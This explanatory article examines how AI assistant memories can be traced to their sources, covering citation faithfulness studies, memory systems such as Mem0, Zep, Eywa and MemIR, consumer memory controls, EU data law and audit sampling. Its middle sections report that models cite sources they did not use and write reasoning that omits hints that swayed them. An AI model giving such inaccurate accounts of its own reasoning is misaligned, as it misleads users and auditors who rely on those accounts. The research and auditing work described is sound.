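This problem is smaller for memories in one way, because a model's weights rarely contain anything about a private person. But older memories cause a similar problem. If claim A is already in the prompt when the process rereads m1 and m2, the model can repeat A from the old memory, and both messages will seem to have had no influence. A developer who wants meaningful scores has to remove the older memory as well.

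### Do models name the sources they used?

Having the model name its sources as it writes the memory takes much less work. Wang and colleagues call such a link *declared* and rank it below both an *instrumented* link, which the software logs, and an *inferred* link, which a person or model establishes afterwards. The evidence on how far to trust declared links comes mainly from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from retrieved passages and cites them by number.

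*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the passage was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a passage that mentions it. The citation can be correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The paper calls this *post-rationalization* and reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

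Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with better controls. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence of its answer. The experimenters then copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage the model had not cited for it, and ask the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still among the five passages.

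With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for only 2.9% on a set that used web pages. Three versions of the model that other groups had trained to search and answer correctly did no better. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. This makes sense, since the training rewarded right answers and didn't check citations. A company that trains its memory writer only on how helpful later answers are will probably see the same result.

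These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Wallat and colleagues used a different and much larger model, and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan show that the words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nobody plants anything, because the model wrote them in the first place. They also concede that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage really does contain the words. A citation that stays where it was isn't necessarily faithful either. The test does establish that shared wording can lead a model to cite a passage.

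That is a problem for inferred memories, whose sources often share few words with the claim. If the system prompts the model for A's source after all three messages have arrived, the model may return m3 because it mentions diabetes, although the October run did not use that message. A user who opens m3 would see the mistake at once, but a developer trying to find out why the system made it would be looking at the wrong message.

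Examining a model's internal activity may eventually give a better test. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activity and check whether the citation changes. This identifies components that affect which source the model cites, but it requires access to the model's internals, as does the method of Liaw and colleagues.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

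Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a system could save that text along with the memory. But the text may omit something that influenced the model or include steps that made no difference, and either error would make it a poor record.

Researchers have tested for omissions in models' explanations by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions and checking whether a model that followed a hint mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports results from an earlier evaluation with six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so an auditor can't rely on detail as a sign of honesty. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may perform differently.

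*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step of a model's reasoning affects its answer by removing one sentence at a time, across 16 models. In most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which their developers had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, depended on their steps much more. The tasks were judging the sentiment of a sentence and solving school-level math problems. A capable model hardly needs to reason to judge sentiment, and when steps are redundant, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, just as claim B still holds if either m2 or m3 is removed. So the low figures don't prove that the reasoning as a whole had no effect on the answer.

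DeepSeek-R1 does fairly well on this test and poorly on the hints. Both results are possible because its written steps can affect its answer even when they leave out something else that also affects it. Likewise, an explanation of a memory could list only messages that contributed to it and still omit the decisive one.

### Should the system store the model's explanation?

An explanation of claim A might read: "The user asked for low-sugar food and about blood sugar meters, which people with diabetes often need." This is not proof of how the model arrived at A, but it is worth storing because it includes the general assumption that connects the messages to the claim, which the log doesn't contain. A user who reads it can object that people also buy meters for their relatives. An auditor can judge whether the argument is good without knowing whether the model followed it.

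If the model writes the explanation before A, the explanation is part of its input when it writes A, and a developer can test its influence by removing or changing it. An explanation written after A can't have affected A. Wallat and colleagues make the same point about systems that add citations to a finished answer, which they call unfaithful by design.

The model's explanation should be a separate entity in the PROV graph, linked to the same run as A. Its source label should be "assistant", since the user asserted none of it, and its link to A should be marked "declared". Workflow systems already store similar comments. Freire and colleagues describe annotations in which scientists note decisions that automatic capture would miss. A colleague can ask the scientist what a note meant, but a model's answer would be another declared explanation.

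The label has to affect how the system uses the explanation. If a later consolidation treats the explanation as a source record, A will appear to have more evidence, although the only new text came from the model that made the guess. The system should therefore exclude explanations from the material it uses to write memories. It should also record when each explanation was written. If a user asks a year later why the assistant believed A and a newer model writes the answer, that answer is a new inference about the earlier one and needs its own activity, model version and date.

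## How do current memory systems link a memory to its sources?

Most of what is publicly known about how assistants link memories to their sources comes from memory systems that developers can add to their own products. The makers of these systems describe them in papers, documentation and sometimes open code, whereas OpenAI doesn't publish the internal design of ChatGPT's memory. The add-on systems differ in how much of the original conversation they keep and whether they check a claim before storing it.

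### Overwriting, adding and invalidating

Mem0, a memory layer for assistants and agents, used to rewrite its memories as new information arrived. One model call extracted facts from a conversation, and a second compared them with the stored memories and chose whether to add, update or delete. If a user moved from New York to San Francisco, the second call could replace the old city. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the company dropped this step in April 2026 because overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact and deletion sometimes removed information that would have mattered later. The current version makes one model call, which can only add memories, so both cities stay in the store. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, retrieval now has to rank the current city above the old one.

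Adding new memories preserves history, but it doesn't protect the user from claim A, "the user has diabetes". If the user explains that the meter was for their father, the system adds a new memory but can still retrieve A. Release notes in NewReleases' *github mem0ai/mem0 ts-v3.0.5* mention a chain that links a memory to the older ones it superseded, and developers can limit a search to the latest memories. This only helps if the system recognizes that the new memory replaces A.

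Mem0's *Memory History* documents a request to its hosted service that returns the old and new text for each change to a memory, along with the conversation that led to it. This record of exposure is probably incomplete. *Mem0*, a May 2026 outside review of the open-source code, found that the prompt for writing memories also includes existing memories and recent messages. If the hosted service builds its prompt the same way, its history would omit claim A as the source of claim C, the blood sugar reminder. The review also found that the open-source version's default records are not enough to reconstruct the exact passage, prompt version or model response behind a memory.

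The redesign also gave facts from the assistant's messages the same weight as facts from the user. This is useful when the assistant has just booked a flight, but risky when it answers the question about the meter with "Since you have diabetes, get one with a large display", because the system can then extract claim A from a sentence the user never wrote. Only a source label would reveal this. Mem0 has one, a field called "attributed_to", but labels can be wrong. NewReleases' *github mem0ai/mem0 ts-v3.0.10* lists a fix to stop the system attributing the assistant's facts to the user.

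Zep, whose open-source component Graphiti builds a graph of facts, keeps each source exactly as it arrived, in a record called an *episode* (Zep, 2026). A model finds people and things in the episodes, and a *fact* is a dated relationship between two of them, such as a patient's allergy to penicillin. Each fact has a list of the episodes that contributed to it, and the list grows when a later episode confirms the fact. If the system decides that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, the merged entry keeps the episodes of both.

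When a new episode contradicts a fact, Zep marks the fact as invalid and records which episode contradicted it. It also records when the fact was true and when the system received the information. If a user mentions in October that they moved in July, Zep records July as the date the old address stopped being valid and October as the date it received this information. An auditor investigating why the assistant used the old address in August needs both dates, which show that the address was already wrong but the user hadn't yet mentioned the move.

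Claim A is harder to handle this way. Message m3, about the father's diabetes, doesn't contradict it, since the user could have the disease too. A therefore stays valid until the user denies it. Even then, an end date would wrongly suggest that the user used to have diabetes.

Like a lineage set, Zep's list of episodes doesn't show how the sources combine. In Zep's medical example, a health record, a lab report and the patient's own message each support the penicillin allergy independently. Claim A, by contrast, needs both m1, about low-sugar breakfasts, and m2, about the blood sugar meter. Zep lets developers filter facts by whether any or all of their episodes have a tag such as "verified". It offers both options because an allergy warning should appear even if most of its sources are unverified, while a record of consent should require that all of them are verified. But the right choice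 also depends on how the system derived the fact. If m1 has the tag and m2 doesn't, the "any" filter treats A as verified, although m1 alone gives almost no reason to believe it.

### Checking a memory before storing it

A link to an episode doesn't establish that the episode supports the fact. *Eywa* (Joshi, May 2026) describes a system that tests for this support before it stores anything, on the principle of "evidence before belief".

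Eywa first stores every user message that enters the pipeline as *evidence*, together with the speaker, the time and the session. Nothing later rewrites this evidence, although the user can have it deleted. Simple rules and a tool that recognizes names then mark *signals* in the text, such as dates, people, sums of money, version numbers and quotations, as well as acts such as decisions and corrections. This step uses no language model, so its output can serve as a check on one. Next, a language model reads a window of evidence and proposes candidate facts. For each candidate f, with evidence window E and signals S, a validator computes

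V(f, E, S) = V_support(f, E) ∧ V_hard(f, S) ∧ V_subject(f, E) ∧ V_act(f, S).

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a candidate has to pass all four checks. If it does, Eywa stores it as a *belief* with a link to its evidence. Otherwise Eywa rejects it or marks it for repair. Here is how claim A would probably fare if the window contained only m1 and m2:

- **Support:** The candidate has to share words with the source text, exactly or approximately. The word "diabetes" is in neither message, so A would probably fail.
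- **Exact values:** Dates, sums, quotations and similar values have to match the source. If the user gave a budget of $40 and the model wrote $400, this check would catch it. A contains no such value, so it passes.
- **Subject:** The person or thing that the claim is about has to appear in the window or among the known entities. The user does, so A passes.
- **Negation and uncertainty:** The candidate has to preserve a "not" or a "maybe" from the source. Neither message contains one, so A passes.

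Only the support check would reject A, and only because A shares too few words with its sources. The check would probably also reject claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", which is true but shares hardly any words with m1 and m2. "The user monitors their own blood sugar" is as doubtful as A, but it might pass because it shares two words with m2. These results depend on how much overlap the validator requires, and Joshi doesn't give a threshold.

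If m3 were also in the window, A could pass the support check on the word "diabetes". A could then pass all four checks, because the subject check tests only whether the user appears in the window, not who has the disease.

Eywa isn't meant to store guesses like A. Joshi lists inferring unsupported facts among the things the system does not attempt. Some inference happens instead when the model answers a question. Developers choose among three sets of instructions for the answering model. The strictest permits only direct evidence, and the loosest lets the model combine specific memories with common knowledge, so it might still guess from m1 and m2 that the user has diabetes. But unless the system stores the reply, the guess affects only that answer and can't become the basis for claim C.

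Eywa also records which facts it gave the answering model for each question. These records link memories to answers, but they don't show which facts the model used.

In Joshi's audit of a small sample, the validator rejected 11 of 132 candidates, most often because they shared too few words with the source or contained invented values. The most dependable of the four checks didn't apply to 67.4% of the candidates because they contained no exact value. Such values are even rarer in casual conversation, appearing in only 59 of the 2,541 facts stored in a database that Eywa built from long everyday dialogues. Joshi doesn't report how many of the 11 rejections were correct or how many of the 121 accepted candidates lacked support, so the 8% rejection rate doesn't show how accurate the validator is.

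### Separating evidence from claims

Another way to prevent bad memories is to restrict the kinds of things a system can store. MemIR, a research system from May 2026, takes this approach (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*). They argue that ordinary memory systems store quotations, summaries and guesses as the same kind of text. In their example, someone asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. Her conversations mention a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and a system that stores these as separate snippets may count the same screenplay more than once.

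MemIR stores typed *atoms*. A *span* is a verbatim piece of conversation, and a *claim* is a factual statement that a model wrote. Other atoms, which Jin and colleagues call cues, record names, times and events to help with search. Only claims count as facts. Every claim or cue x also has to satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S,

where S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that x cites. In words, x has to cite at least one span and can't cite anything except spans.

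This rule prevents the system from basing one memory on another. Claim C rests only on claim A, which isn't a span, so C would need a citation to one of the user's messages. The weakness is that the model that writes the claim also supplies the citation, which Wang and colleagues would call a declared link. Software can confirm that the cited span exists, but MemIR has no separate check that it supports the claim, so the model could satisfy the rule by citing m2 for C.

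MemIR would at least be unlikely to derive claim A from m1 and m2 together. Its model writes claims for one page of conversation at a time, with a little text from the neighbouring pages. The user sent the messages over some weeks, so they would probably be on different pages. However, MemIR could make a similar error from m2 alone, because its claim-writing prompt tells the model not to record that someone said or asked something. The model should instead record the underlying fact, or skip the message if there isn't one. The most faithful memory of m2 is that the user asked about blood sugar meters. To follow the prompt, the model has to drop that memory or turn the question into a fact, such as "The user needs a blood sugar meter".

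When a search finds a span or a cue, MemIR passes on the claims linked to it, each in a *bundle* with its evidence. It discards results that have no linked claim. In one test case, the search found a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. A model selected the later claim as the answer and kept the earlier one only for contrast. This keeps the user's history intact, but the system has to resolve the conflict again whenever someone asks.

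Jin and colleagues tested the design by removing four parts, one at a time. Without claims, the model had to answer from spans or whole pages. Without cues, it lost the extra information about names, times and events. A third version let search results reach the answer stage without a linked claim, and a fourth presented claims and evidence as a flat list instead of in bundles. Jin and colleagues describe harm from each removal. Without claims, for example, the model tends to confuse text on the right topic with an established fact.

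These ablations are the closest any of the papers comes to testing provenance, but each one also changes the text that the answering model reads. They suggest that well-organized evidence improves answers. To isolate the value of the links, the experimenters would have to remove them without changing the text. They would also have to check whether the links lead to the right spans, which question-answering accuracy doesn't measure.

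### Citing only what the model opened

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, August 2026) describes a system that the two develop at Zero Labs. It turns chats, files and connected accounts into a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of documents about the user. The paper adds a rule for answers, and two definitions govern how the system uses these records.

A *provenanced item* is a pair (x, π(x)), where x is an item in memory and

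π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩.

The item's origin, o(x), must be SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL. The creation time t(x) never changes. The pointer ev(x) leads back to the original material, possibly through summaries. Claim A would have the origin INFER and a pointer to m1 and m2. INFER is more useful here than "user" or "assistant" because an auditor can see directly from it that the user didn't state the claim.

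The other definition concerns an answer a, the set C of items that it cites, and a confidence κ. Let O be the set of items that the model opened while it worked on the answer. Then (a, C, κ) is *citation-locked* if

- C ⊆ O, so the model opened everything that it cites, and
- for every atomic claim in a, meaning each separate statement, some item in C supports it.

If the model can't find such a set C, it has to decline to answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that fabrication is "structurally excluded rather than merely discouraged".

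That conclusion is too strong. Software can enforce C ⊆ O by preventing the model from citing items it hasn't opened, and this rules out references to items that don't exist. But whether an item supports a statement is a judgment, and the paper describes no independent check of it. A model could open m4, the question about train times, and cite it for the statement that the user has diabetes, and the software would accept the citation. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, a few planted words drew a citation away from the right article. The model had been given both passages, so this part of the lock would have accepted either of them.

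Even a perfect support check at this stage would let claim A through, because the lock applies to items in the memory store, which can include inferred memories. If A is in the store, the model can open it, answer that the user has diabetes, and cite A. The answer is citation-locked, since the model opened A and A supports the answer. The error occurred earlier, when the system wrote A, and the citation now makes the claim look well sourced.

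To catch the error, someone has to trace ev(A) back to m1 and m2 and check whether they support A. Zhu and Wu's definition requires a single item that supports each statement, so it would be strict if a system applied it at that level. A would fail because neither m1 nor m2 supports it alone. Claim B would also fail until m3 arrived, since m3 supports it without help. That strictness may be reasonable for claims about health.

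Zhu and Wu also try to keep errors out of the documents about the user. In one passage, they describe building these documents from the user's own notes using a fixed mapping, so that the system "cannot invent or drift from what the user wrote". In another, they describe a language model distilling the documents from the raw sources, and the guarantee does not hold for that method.

| System | Link to the source | Check before storing | When information changes |
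|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (since April 2026) | Hosted service: the conversation behind each change | Removes exact duplicates | Adds a memory next to the old one |
| Zep and Graphiti | List of verbatim episodes for each fact | No support check described | Marks the old fact invalid and records the episode responsible |
| Eywa | Link to the unaltered message | Word overlap, exact values, subject, negation and uncertainty | Marks the old fact as superseded |
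| MemIR | Verbatim spans that the model cites | Requires at least one span | Keeps both claims; a model chooses when answering |
| Agent Zero Memory | Pointer to the original, possibly through summaries | No support check described | Adds a dated event |

### What the benchmark scores measure

Most of these systems have high benchmark scores, all reported by their own developers. LoCoMo, a common benchmark, has 1,540 standard questions about ten long conversations, and LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories. Agent Zero Memory scored 93.6% on LoCoMo and 95.6% on LongMemEval. Mem0's announcement gives scores of 92.5% and 94.4%, but its migration guide gives 91.6% and 93.4%. Eywa scored 90.2% and 88.2%. MemIR, using GPT-4.1-mini, had the best scores from an AI judge in three of LoCoMo's four categories. It also averaged 48.3% on BEAM-100K, a harder benchmark, where the next-best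 system reached 40.7%.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On LoCoMo, Zep scores 59.2% in Joshi's comparison and 75.1% in Zhu and Wu's. Mem0 scores 64.6% in the first and 92.5% in the second, a difference partly due to its redesign. Zhu and Wu report the new Mem0's score but describe the old design, which overwrote memories. Jin and colleagues avoid some of these problems by evaluating every system on LoCoMo with the same judge and instructions.

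The score also depends heavily on the choice of model. Joshi had Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, answer LoCoMo questions from memories it had written itself, and 69.1% of the answers were correct. This rose to 79.7% when the same model used memories written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both runs used Eywa, so the score improved without any change to the provenance design.

None of the papers compares a system with and without its provenance. Joshi reports no ablations. Zhu and Wu restricted only the search method, which lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.8 points, and left tests of the memory components for later. Hiding the links in Eywa might not change its score, because by default the answering model receives short facts without the evidence behind them.

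LoCoMo's questions are also a poor test of inferred memories, because they mostly test whether a system can find something that is in the conversations. Claim A causes harm even when nobody asks about diabetes, for example when the assistant adjusts its dinner suggestions. LoCoMo has 446 adversarial questions, which Joshi considers important for testing how systems handle false premises, but the usual headline score and Joshi's own score both exclude them.

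The better evidence for keeping a trail comes from Eywa's failures. It got 59 LongMemEval questions wrong, and Joshi used the stored traces to find where each one failed. In 27 cases, the search missed the relevant fact. In 12, the system found a candidate but dropped it before the answer stage, and in another 12, the writing model had never extracted the fact. Seven questions required combining several memories, and in one case the answering model failed to use evidence it had. A developer can use this breakdown to decide what to repair, but can't do that from the 88.2% score alone. The breakdown has no category for false memories, so it can't show whether the same traces would help an auditor find claim A.

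## What can users and auditors of deployed assistants trace today?

Joshi could find the step where Eywa failed because the system stored its traces and its developer could open them. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini see only what the company displays. All three let users read and correct at least some of what the assistant remembers, and can show that an answer drew on a past chat. In their help pages, none of the companies describes a link from a memory back to the messages it came from.

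### ChatGPT's two screens

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a dessert "because of your diabetes". The user may want to know which memory the answer used, and then where that memory came from. ChatGPT gives some help with identifying the memory but very little with tracing its source.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a control called Sources that shows some of the context behind a personalized answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). It may appear below a response and list a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. The user can open the item, delete the chat, correct the saved memory or mark the source as not relevant. If the list includes claim A, "the user has diabetes", as a saved memory, the user can remove it in seconds.

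OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's Sources list may not show every factor that shaped a response, so an answer may have used something that isn't listed. OpenAI also doesn't explain how ChatGPT picks the items, so a listed chat may have changed the answer or may only have been in the prompt. If the user shares the conversation through a link to get a second opinion, the link leaves out the memory sources.

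For the second question, the user can open the memory summary. OpenAI calls it a high-level view and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A memory inferred from several chats could easily fall into that last group. If A does appear, the user can highlight it and type a correction, but OpenAI mentions no way to open m1 and m2, the messages about low-sugar breakfasts and the blood sugar meter. OpenAI suggests chatting with the model to learn more about a particular area, but the reply would be a new explanation, not a record of how ChatGPT arrived at A.

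The missing link also makes deletion harder. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future mentions but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that ChatGPT created from it, so OpenAI tells users to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copy in files or connected apps. To follow that advice, users have to know which chat it was. If ChatGPT inferred the memory, they may never have stated the information in any chat, only hinted at it in several.

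OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 21 September 2026 describe a Privacy Center that gathers information about memory and other settings in one place and links to the existing controls. OpenAI mentions no new way to trace a memory.

### Claude and Gemini

Claude's list should be more complete than ChatGPT's summary. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, everything Claude remembers appears in the list under separate topics. When Claude refers to an earlier conversation, it adds citations that link to the original chat. These citations explain Claude's answers, but Anthropic describes no similar links for the topics, although Claude writes them during a chat and could store that chat's identifier with them.

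Users who let Claude remember sensitive topics do see a message each time it saves a memory about one. A user who had just asked about the meter would therefore see, while the question was still on the screen, that Claude had saved something about their health.

Claude's previous memory was, in one respect, more closely tied to its sources than the current version. It combined insights from many chats into a summary that it updated every 24 hours, and the update removed content from any conversation the user had deleted. Exported chat summaries also stayed tied to their source conversations. The redesign made each memory easier to read, but a memory now remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, and the user has to delete it separately.

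Google was the last of the three to add a summary. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, Keverenge (2026) reported on 10 November that the summary was officially available to adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but that it also worked on a free account elsewhere. Users can add, correct and delete information in it.

Gemini can also show a "Previous chats" label below an answer that used them. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says this label may occasionally be displayed incorrectly. This is a more serious limit than an incomplete list, because users can't fully trust even the sources shown. For connected apps such as Gmail, Google's *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't.

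Deleting a chat has more effect in Gemini than in competing assistants. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop personalizing answers with information from it. If the information came from a connected app, Google told users in March 2026 to delete every chat that contained it and also disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in the app or a remaining chat.

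| Product | From an answer to what it used | From a memory to its messages | After the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sources, possibly incomplete | No link described | A saved memory made from it may remain |
| Claude | Citations to past chats | No link described | Memories made from it remain |
| Gemini | "Previous chats" label, sometimes wrong | No link described | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers |

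### Following 2,050 memories back to a message

ChatGPT's settings don't link a memory to the message it came from, but its exported data did, at least for saved memories. Dash and colleagues used this link in their February 2026 audit. Their 80 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, had requested their ChatGPT data under European data protection law and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

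ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named *bio*. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation, "model set context updated", and used a "parent" field in the export to find the call that contained the memory's text. They treated the user message immediately before that call as the memory's trigger. This gave them 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

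The method shows when ChatGPT wrote a memory, but not the memory's full lineage. If ChatGPT had written claim A right after the user asked about the meter, the trace would lead to m2 but leave out the earlier message about breakfasts, which A is also based on.

To find out who initiated the memories, Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages matched, so the search detected no request for 96% of the memories. It may have missed some requests, because the phrases they list are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. It could also miss indirect requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam". But it would have had to miss hundreds of requests to lower the 96% figure much.

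GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled the content of the memories and found personal data in 28% of them, but this figure is uncertain. When two of the researchers labeled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74%. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also defines personal data much more broadly than the figure suggests. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so even "User likes Nirvana" is personal data when it is attached to someone's account. The 28% is probably closer to the share of entries with an obvious identifier or personal attribute, such as a name or occupation.

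The model also found that 7% of the memories contained data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as information about health or religion. The memories of 35% of participants contained health information. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

For another 52% figure, the share of memories with psychological content, the researchers and the model agreed more often, giving the same labels 93% of the time. But the category is very broad. Of these memories, 73% contained a "desire", which could be any preference or goal, and 14% contained an emotion. One entry recorded that a user finds marijuana helps them slow down and not rush through tasks. That is far more revealing than a taste in music, but both would count equally toward the 52%.

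Dash and colleagues also had open models imitate ChatGPT's memory writer, using examples from five users. Two of the researchers judged roughly 80% of the imitations they checked to be highly similar to the real memories. An auditor without access to ChatGPT's internals could use such a model to predict which messages are likely to produce sensitive memories, but not to determine why ChatGPT wrote a particular memory.

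### Why 84% is the wrong number to quote

The audit's best-known figure, 84%, is the average word overlap, although Dash and colleagues report it as the share of memories "directly grounded in user context". Comparing their own figures with the average grade from the model that judged support shows that the overlap also depends heavily on which text they compared.

| Comparison text | Words matched | Average grade (1–5) |
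|---|---|---|
| Triggering message only | 47% | 3.4 |
| Plus earlier user messages in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Full user history, including earlier memories | 84% | 4.25 |

Word overlap and support rise together at first, which makes sense because people often explain themselves over several messages. But from the second row to the last, overlap rises by 21 percentage points and the support grade by only 0.14.

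Part of the reason may be that the comparison text now includes memories that ChatGPT wrote itself. Suppose it stored claim A in March and "The user manages diabetes through diet" in June. The word "diabetes" in the second memory matches the first, even if the user never wrote it. If earlier memories influence later ones, as Dash and colleagues suggest they may, the 84% partly measures how consistent ChatGPT is with itself. Longer texts also match more words by chance. Comparing each memory with another user's history of the same length would show how much of the overlap is due to chance.

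The judge's grades are better evidence. They put 77% of memories in the top two categories and 4% in the lowest. But they have a milder version of the same problem, because the judge also read the earlier memories and could treat an old error as support for a new one.

### Does background synthesis leave a message to trace?

The audit worked because ChatGPT wrote each saved memory at a particular point in a chat and logged the tool call. The background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, runs outside any single chat, so there may be no triggering message for an auditor to find. For a user with two years of chats, a log of everything the process read might list thousands of messages for a single sentence of memory.

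Some memory changes happen without a new message from the user. In OpenAI's Singapore example, ChatGPT changes a planned trip into a past one because July is over. If the user canceled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the new memory is false, and it is based only on an old message and a date. An accurate lineage would have to include the date and the assumption that the trip went ahead.

The text can also change again before anyone checks it because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT keeps revising what it retains from past chats. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans but doesn't mention one for the summary. A user who notices a false sentence one day might not find it the next, and would not know whether ChatGPT had corrected it or just left it out of the summary.

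### What European law adds

Users in the EU have rights beyond what the settings pages offer. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, and Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected. In addition to the memory summary, Google offers a form for requesting corrections to personal data in Gemini's answers.

Both rights extend to inferences. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. Claim A is therefore the user's personal data even though the user never said it. In *OT* (2022), the Court applied the stricter rules for sensitive data to information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, so Claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", could count as health data.

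The most useful ruling for tracing is *F.F.* (2023), in which the Court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. Companies may have to include extracts from documents or databases if people need them to exercise their rights. The Court added that context is essential when a company has generated the data from other data. This applies to inferred memories, since nobody can properly check "the user has diabetes" without m1 and m2. But the ruling doesn't clearly oblige a company to reconstruct a lineage it never recorded. Similarly, for data that a company did not collect from the person, Article 15 requires "any available information" about the source, which excludes links the system never stored.

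The Court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It would not cover a dinner suggestion, but it might cover an employer's software rejecting an applicant partly because of something an assistant remembered.

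Claim A is straightforward to correct because it is false as a description of the user. A memory labeled as an inference is harder to challenge. If the system had stored "The user may have diabetes, inferred from a question about meters", the company could reply that this accurately records a guess. *Nowak* partly supports that reply, because the Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data were collected. Article 16 would still allow the user to ask the company to complete the memory by adding that the meter is for their father. It would be odd if labeling inferences honestly made them harder to remove, and a delete button would probably serve users better than an argument about accuracy.

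People may also have to provide evidence that a record is wrong. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about the gender recorded in an asylum register, the Court accepted that an authority can ask for relevant and sufficient evidence of an error, although it can't demand proof of surgery. Few people could easily prove that they don't have diabetes, but the source records would help in this case because m3 shows who the user meant.

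Researchers also depend on these rights, since Dash and colleagues obtained their data through access requests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that companies could refuse or charge for requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. The change could obstruct audits based on donated data, depending on how companies and courts read that wording. Data protection authorities are in a stronger position because Article 58 lets them carry out audits and demand access to the information they need.

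### How many memories should an auditor check?

A user can recognize claim A as false. An auditor has to estimate how common such errors are across many users, usually from a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 300 memories at random and finds that 12 of them, or 4%, are unsupported. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) ≈ 0.022.

The true rate is plausibly between 1.8% and 6.2%. The formula behind this range is slightly inaccurate for rare errors. The Wilson interval, which handles them better, runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. A sample of 300 memories is enough to rule out an error rate of 15%, but not to tell whether an update has reduced the rate from 5% to 3%. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 1,475 memories.

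The calculation assumes independent draws, but memories from one person usually aren't independent. If someone often asks questions on behalf of relatives, the assistant will store many errors like claim A about them. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of memories per user and ρ measures how much errors cluster within users. If the auditor takes ten memories from each of thirty users and ρ is 0.1, the variance nearly doubles and the margin grows from 2.2 to 3.1 points. The 4% in the audit by Dash and colleagues comes from 65 people with about 32 memories each, so with the same ρ its margin would be about 1.7 points instead of 0.8.

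A larger sample doesn't reduce the judge's error rate. If the judge wrongly fails 4% of sound memories, a flawless system would appear to have a 4% error rate. Dash and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings on 50 memories, ten from each grade, and found 93.7% agreement. That is good for a five-point scale, but it leaves real doubt about a category that contains only 4% of the entries. An auditor should have people reread every memory the judge fails and a sample of those it passes.

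A sample can miss rare but serious errors. If the auditor finds no invented diagnoses among 300 memories, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n when a sample of n contains no cases. A 1% rate could affect many people in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so it would make sense to sample health memories separately and more heavily.

### Can the auditor trust the list?

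An auditor who randomly samples sentences from ChatGPT's memory summary learns nothing about the details the summary leaves out. If users delete the false memories they notice, a sample of the remaining ones will also overstate how accurate the system's original memories were. The auditor therefore needs a list of every memory the system created, including later edits and deletions.

For business customers of Claude, Anthropic includes memories in an organization's data exports but doesn't log individual members' edits to them. An auditor reading an export therefore can't tell from the log whether Claude or the user wrote a particular sentence.

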